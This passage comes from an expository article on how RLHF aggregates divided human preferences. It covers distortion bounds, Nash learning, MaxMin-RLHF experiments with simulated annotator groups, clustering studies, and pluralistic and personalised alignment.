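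No method can be perfect, because comparisons don't show how much people care. Suppose s = 5, 32% of users give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, and the other 68% give A 0 and B 0.2. A wins half of all comparisons, but its average utility is 0.32 and B's is 0.14. If A and B are swapped, the comparisons look the same and B is the better response. A policy that gives each response half the time achieves an average utility of 0.23 in both populations, so its distortion on this pair is 1.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which response has the higher average utility.

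If each user makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues proved, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For s = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average utility. Without a KL limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, RLHF's distortion is at least about s when s is large, which is twice the minimum, and at most of order s². With that limit, it can grow exponentially in s, and if developers choose the two responses in each comparison in a correlated way, it can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed s.

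Nash learning from human feedback attains the minimum with or without a KL limit. It uses no reward model and treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and a policy scores when people prefer its response to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats on average. In the cycle above, the equilibrium policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

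A method with the best worst-case guarantee for average utility can still serve a minority badly. When one response wins a majority against every other, Nash learning without a KL limit always gives that response. In the 60/40 example this is A, the last choice of 40% of annotators, whereas the Borda count picked B. In the 80/20 population with two responses, Nash learning always gives the majority's favourite. The policy mixes responses only if no response beats all the others, although *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* presents Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences.

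Distortion and the alignment gap also have different causes. Distortion comes from missing information, and a developer who knew everyone's utilities could eliminate it. The alignment gap would remain, because the policy with the highest average utility can still be far from what a particular group wants. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) connect the two problems in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They note that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not the groups within it, and they train a policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. With enough data, this policy achieves the optimal distortion bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The method must know users' groups when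 it answers them, because it works by treating groups differently.

### Why RLHF can still work

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses why RLHF succeeds in practice despite breaking so many conditions. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, it proves that RLHF follows pairwise majorities, and picks a response that beats all others if there is one, provided that a single evaluator labels each comparison. When the data covers every pair with one label each, a response's Borda count depends only on how many others it beat, so a response that beat them all must come first. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person, so the guarantee applies only to the recorded labels and does not protect people who would have chosen differently.

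Siththaranjan and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that pooled fitting generally ranks responses by average utility if people's valuations vary around the average in the same way for every response. That condition is plausible when annotators differ mainly through random error, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where one small group has far more at stake in one particular answer. These replies fit the observation that RLHF works well where people largely agree, but they do not refute the argument about divided groups.

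### Was the 2024 result the first?

Chakraborty and colleagues presented their impossibility result as the first for RLHF with a single reward, which is wrong as a general claim. Mishra had published impossibility results for RLHF four months earlier, and also believed them to be new. In December 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved that pooled fitting acts as a voting rule and described how it can harm a minority. A 2020 study by Noothigattu and others, which Ge and colleagues build on, examined which voting axioms fitted rewards satisfy. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation behind the Borda result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

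It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Chakraborty and colleagues were the first to state a lower bound on how far a trained policy falls short for a particular group. Neither Mishra nor Siththaranjan and colleagues give such a bound. But Chakraborty and colleagues had not yet proved theirs in February 2024, because their original lemma was false. Ge and colleagues list the paper among a "slew of independent, concurrent papers" connecting social choice and RLHF, most of which appeared in the first months of 2024.

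## Experiments with divided groups, and the proposed remedies

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues used simulated annotators to test how much a group loses when developers train a real language model on pooled preferences. The proofs do not show the size of this loss.

### The 2024 experiments

The smaller test used GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, to write film reviews. The majority, which supplied 80% of the comparisons, always preferred the text that an automatic classifier rated more positive. The other 20% came from a minority that preferred the shorter text. After RLHF with a single reward, the model wrote very positive reviews that were much longer than the minority wanted. Chakraborty and colleagues published these results only as graphs.

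One group wanted short reviews and the other wanted positive ones. These preferences hardly conflict, since a review can be both, and each group was nearly indifferent to the quality the other cared about. MaxMin-RLHF did produce short, positive reviews. The test therefore shows that training on a pooled reward left the minority's preference unmet even though the model could have satisfied it with little loss to the majority.

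The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and groups with opposite preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a one-sentence instruction for each group. In the dataset called P1, group P1A wanted responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and group P1B wanted responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. In P2, one group wanted concise responses and the other wanted very informative ones. In P3, one group wanted friendly, funny responses and the other wanted unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing.

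Chakraborty and colleagues fitted a single reward to P1 while varying the ratio of P1A to P1B users. They then trained a policy on each reward and had GPT-4 compare each policy's responses with those of the original Tulu2-7B, according to each group's preferences. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training | Reward accuracy, P1A | Reward accuracy, P1B | Win rate, P1A | Win rate, P1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
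| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5 | 60.0 |

When majority annotators outnumbered minority annotators 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. Most of the drop in accuracy had occurred by 2:1, when the minority still made up a third of the annotators.

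### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF requires data on which comparisons came from the same annotator, but not on which group the annotator belongs to. It starts with a fixed number of reward models, two in these experiments. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model under which that person's choices are most probable, then refits each model to the comparisons of the people assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. In the tests, it had sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds.

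The next stage trains a single policy towards the objective

max_π min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each update, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward under the current policy. It then adjusts the policy to increase the reward of the group with the lowest average, with the usual KL penalty. If this makes another group the worst off, the next update uses that group's reward instead.

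On P1, the resulting policy had win rates of 57.5% and 60.0%, compared with 55.1% and 45.1% for the single reward at 10:1. The minority's win rate also rose on the other datasets, from 46.0% to 56.0% on P2 and from 45.0% to 55.6% on P3.

### How much the 2024 tests show

A group defined by a single sentence is far more uniform than a real one, and the algorithm started with the number of groups fixed at two. GPT-4 also supplied the preferences and judged the results, so a policy could score well by matching GPT-4's simulation of a PhD student's preferences.

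The win rates come from only 50 prompts. If each prompt is judged once, the standard error of a win rate is about seven percentage points, so chance could explain why P1B did better at 6:1 than at 2:1. The minority's gain over the 10:1 baseline is 10 to 15 points on all three datasets, so it is less likely to be chance.

But that baseline favors MaxMin-RLHF. Chakraborty and colleagues describe running the clustering on evenly divided annotators, so the MaxMin policy apparently had balanced data as well as separate rewards. The single reward at 1:1 is a fairer comparison. Under it, the second group's win rates on the three datasets were 52.0%, 54.0% and 52.6%, against 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6% under MaxMin-RLHF. On P2 and P3, the advantage is only two or three points, so balancing the data may provide much of the benefit.

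The groups also probably agreed more than their instructions suggest, since some responses are better for either reader. If both groups judged the same test pairs, the reward model could match only one group's preference wherever they disagreed. Its accuracies for the two groups at a 1:1 ratio add up to 137%, which is possible only if the groups agreed on at least 37% of the pairs.

### Later simulations and real annotators

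Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) ran a newer simulation in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, using 971 comparisons from 60 artificial raters. The raters were split equally among those who preferred concise, detailed and technical answers. A single reward predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, and separate rewards for three inferred clusters predicted 67.9%. The difference between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The paper calls one group the majority, but all three were the same size, so group size can't explain the unequal results under the single reward. Random guessing would have been more accurate than the single reward, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from a weak baseline. Gopinadh and colleagues did not train a policy.

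The gain was much smaller with real people. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, studied 21 paid annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of choices, and separate models for two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are barely better than guessing. Shashidhar and colleagues report the single model's accuracy only for all annotators together, so it is unclear whether each cluster gained. They call the work preliminary. It is weak evidence for clustering and gives no reason to expect gains in ordinary data as large as those in the simulations.

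A much larger survey, reported by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found substantial disagreement among 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Choices varied widely within every country, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. Because the researchers selected responses that differed in this way, the survey doesn't show how often people disagree about an ordinary pair of responses.

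People's scores formed a single peak around the balanced response, with many people on every side of it, rather than splitting into two camps like those of the simulated groups. Clustering such a population divides a continuum, so a person near a boundary may have more in common with people across it than with much of their own cluster.

Zhang and colleagues also found a problem that separate rewards cannot solve. They tested 21 language models on the same prompts, and the models' English responses matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model produced four responses to a prompt, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. If annotators never see the response they would prefer, no reward model can learn that they prefer it. Even PRISM, which Zhang and colleagues call the most diverse open preference dataset before theirs, contained responses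 too similar for standard training methods to learn these differences. Asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised that figure from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

Survey answers also show that the result can depend on how groups' preferences are combined. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) used a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. Fitting one reward to everyone's pooled preferences follows the Borda ranking, which put the third of the four answers first, although it was no group's favourite.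 Averaging people's rewards put "not at all likely" first.

### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

Developers need data that reveals a minority before they can protect it. If each person makes only one comparison, the 80/20 population looks the same as one in which everyone chooses A with probability 0.74.

Having each person judge the same kind of choice twice, independently, would distinguish the two populations. People would repeat their first choice 0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 62% of the time in the uniform population and 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time in the divided one.

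In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) proved what researchers can learn about a population's preferences from one or two comparisons per person. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, that every person's vector of weights has length one, and that researchers can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction of feature space. With one comparison from each person in a large population, researchers can find the response with the highest average utility. But they can't learn how widely utilities vary between people, so they can't choose a response that takes inequality into account. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. One comparison is also enough if people answer only when their preference is strong.

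The assumption about length fixes the scale of everyone's utility. Without it, anonymous comparisons cannot identify even the average. But Shirali and colleagues found that pairs of labels from the same person allow an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

More comparisons don't remove every ambiguity. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a split vote may come from people who have no preference but must pick a response. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that recommends richer feedback, such as ternary choices, when developers can't observe the groups. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that some values can't be detected however many separate choices a person makes.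 For example, a person may want two goods to go to two different people. When asked about one good at a time, that person has no reason to favour either recipient, so the answers never reveal this wish.

### One policy that protects the worst-off group

In the 80/20 example at β = 1, the MaxMin policy gives A half the time, as the starting model did, so both groups return to an alignment gap of 0.51. Under the pooled policy, the gap is 1.16 for the minority and 0.10 for the majority. MaxMin therefore helps the minority but hurts the majority, and it raises the average gap, weighted by group share, from 0.31 to 0.51. When two groups have opposite and equally strong preferences, protecting the worst-off group can mean not training on the question.

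The MaxMin objective ignores group size, so the policy would be the same if the minority were 1% of the population. The main objection is that serving a very small group can greatly reduce the total utility of everyone else. One reply is that pooling preferences can make the same people lose repeatedly. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style, who gets a model that matches none of them. Other objectives compromise between the average and the minimum. Ge and colleagues consider one that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of people's utilities from their average, so developers can choose how much inequality matters.

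A more technical objection is that MaxMin-RLHF has to compare one group's reward with another's, but the preference data fix only the differences between rewards within each group. Adding one point to every reward for the minority would fit the data equally well but make the minority look better off. The MaxMin policy would then give A about 73% of the time, almost the same as the pooled policy's 74%, so an arbitrary constant can remove nearly all the minority's protection.

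Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. This rules out using the minimum of the groups' rewards. They recommend the average reward, although learning it requires information about annotators.

A defender of MaxMin-RLHF could compare alignment gaps instead of rewards, because any added constant cancels out of a gap. Scale would still be a problem, because a group that chooses more consistently gets larger reward differences whether or not it cares more. Deciding whose loss is greater requires further evidence or a moral judgement.

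### Several answers, or a different one for each user

Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that reflect several legitimate points of view instead of a single average view. A 2024 roadmap by Taylor Sorensen and co-authors describes three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers together. A steerable model adopts a perspective the user requests, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

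Presenting a range of answers suits a contested moral question, but somebody must decide which answers are reasonable. A range is also less useful when a user wants one finished letter in one tone. For such cases, Halpern and colleagues mention distilling several outputs into a consensus statement, but this brings back the problem of combining views.

Matching a population's distribution does not guarantee that a minority does well. In the 80/20 example, the pooled policy at β = 1 matches the distribution, but the minority still has a gap of 1.16 because each user receives a random draw regardless of what that user wants. The case for matching the distribution is stronger over repeated use. Halpern and colleagues argue that sampling from several policies keeps a model from repeating a few high-reward responses, which can help in creative work. They describe a method that fits a small set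 of rewards whose combined choices match the population's, without first sorting annotators into groups.

A steerable model can eliminate both gaps in the example if it correctly identifies the user's group. A user who receives the other group's policy has a gap of 1.76, which is worse than under the pooled policy. Minority users still do better on average with steering than with pooling unless the model misidentifies them about two-thirds of the time. Majority users have little to gain from steering, and they do worse on average once the model misidentifies them more than about 6% of the time.

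Personalisation goes further by treating each user as having their own reward. Gârbacea calls this a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that it helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. She cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation. The claim depends on identifying preferences accurately, as the 6% figure shows. Training a separate model for every user would be impractical, so developers learn a few numbers that locate each user in a shared space of preferences, or put the user's stated preferences and past conversations in the prompt.

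The most serious objection is that a model can satisfy a user's preferences and still harm the user. It may reinforce existing beliefs, hold people to values they would otherwise outgrow, or use what it knows about them to manipulate them. Gârbacea's reply is bounded personalisation, in which safety rules apply to everyone and the model adapts only within them. Shirali and colleagues also accept that one policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. This division is sensible for tone or technical detail, but people also disagree about where the limits should be. Since the limits must be the same for everyone, developers still have to combine conflicting preferences to set them.
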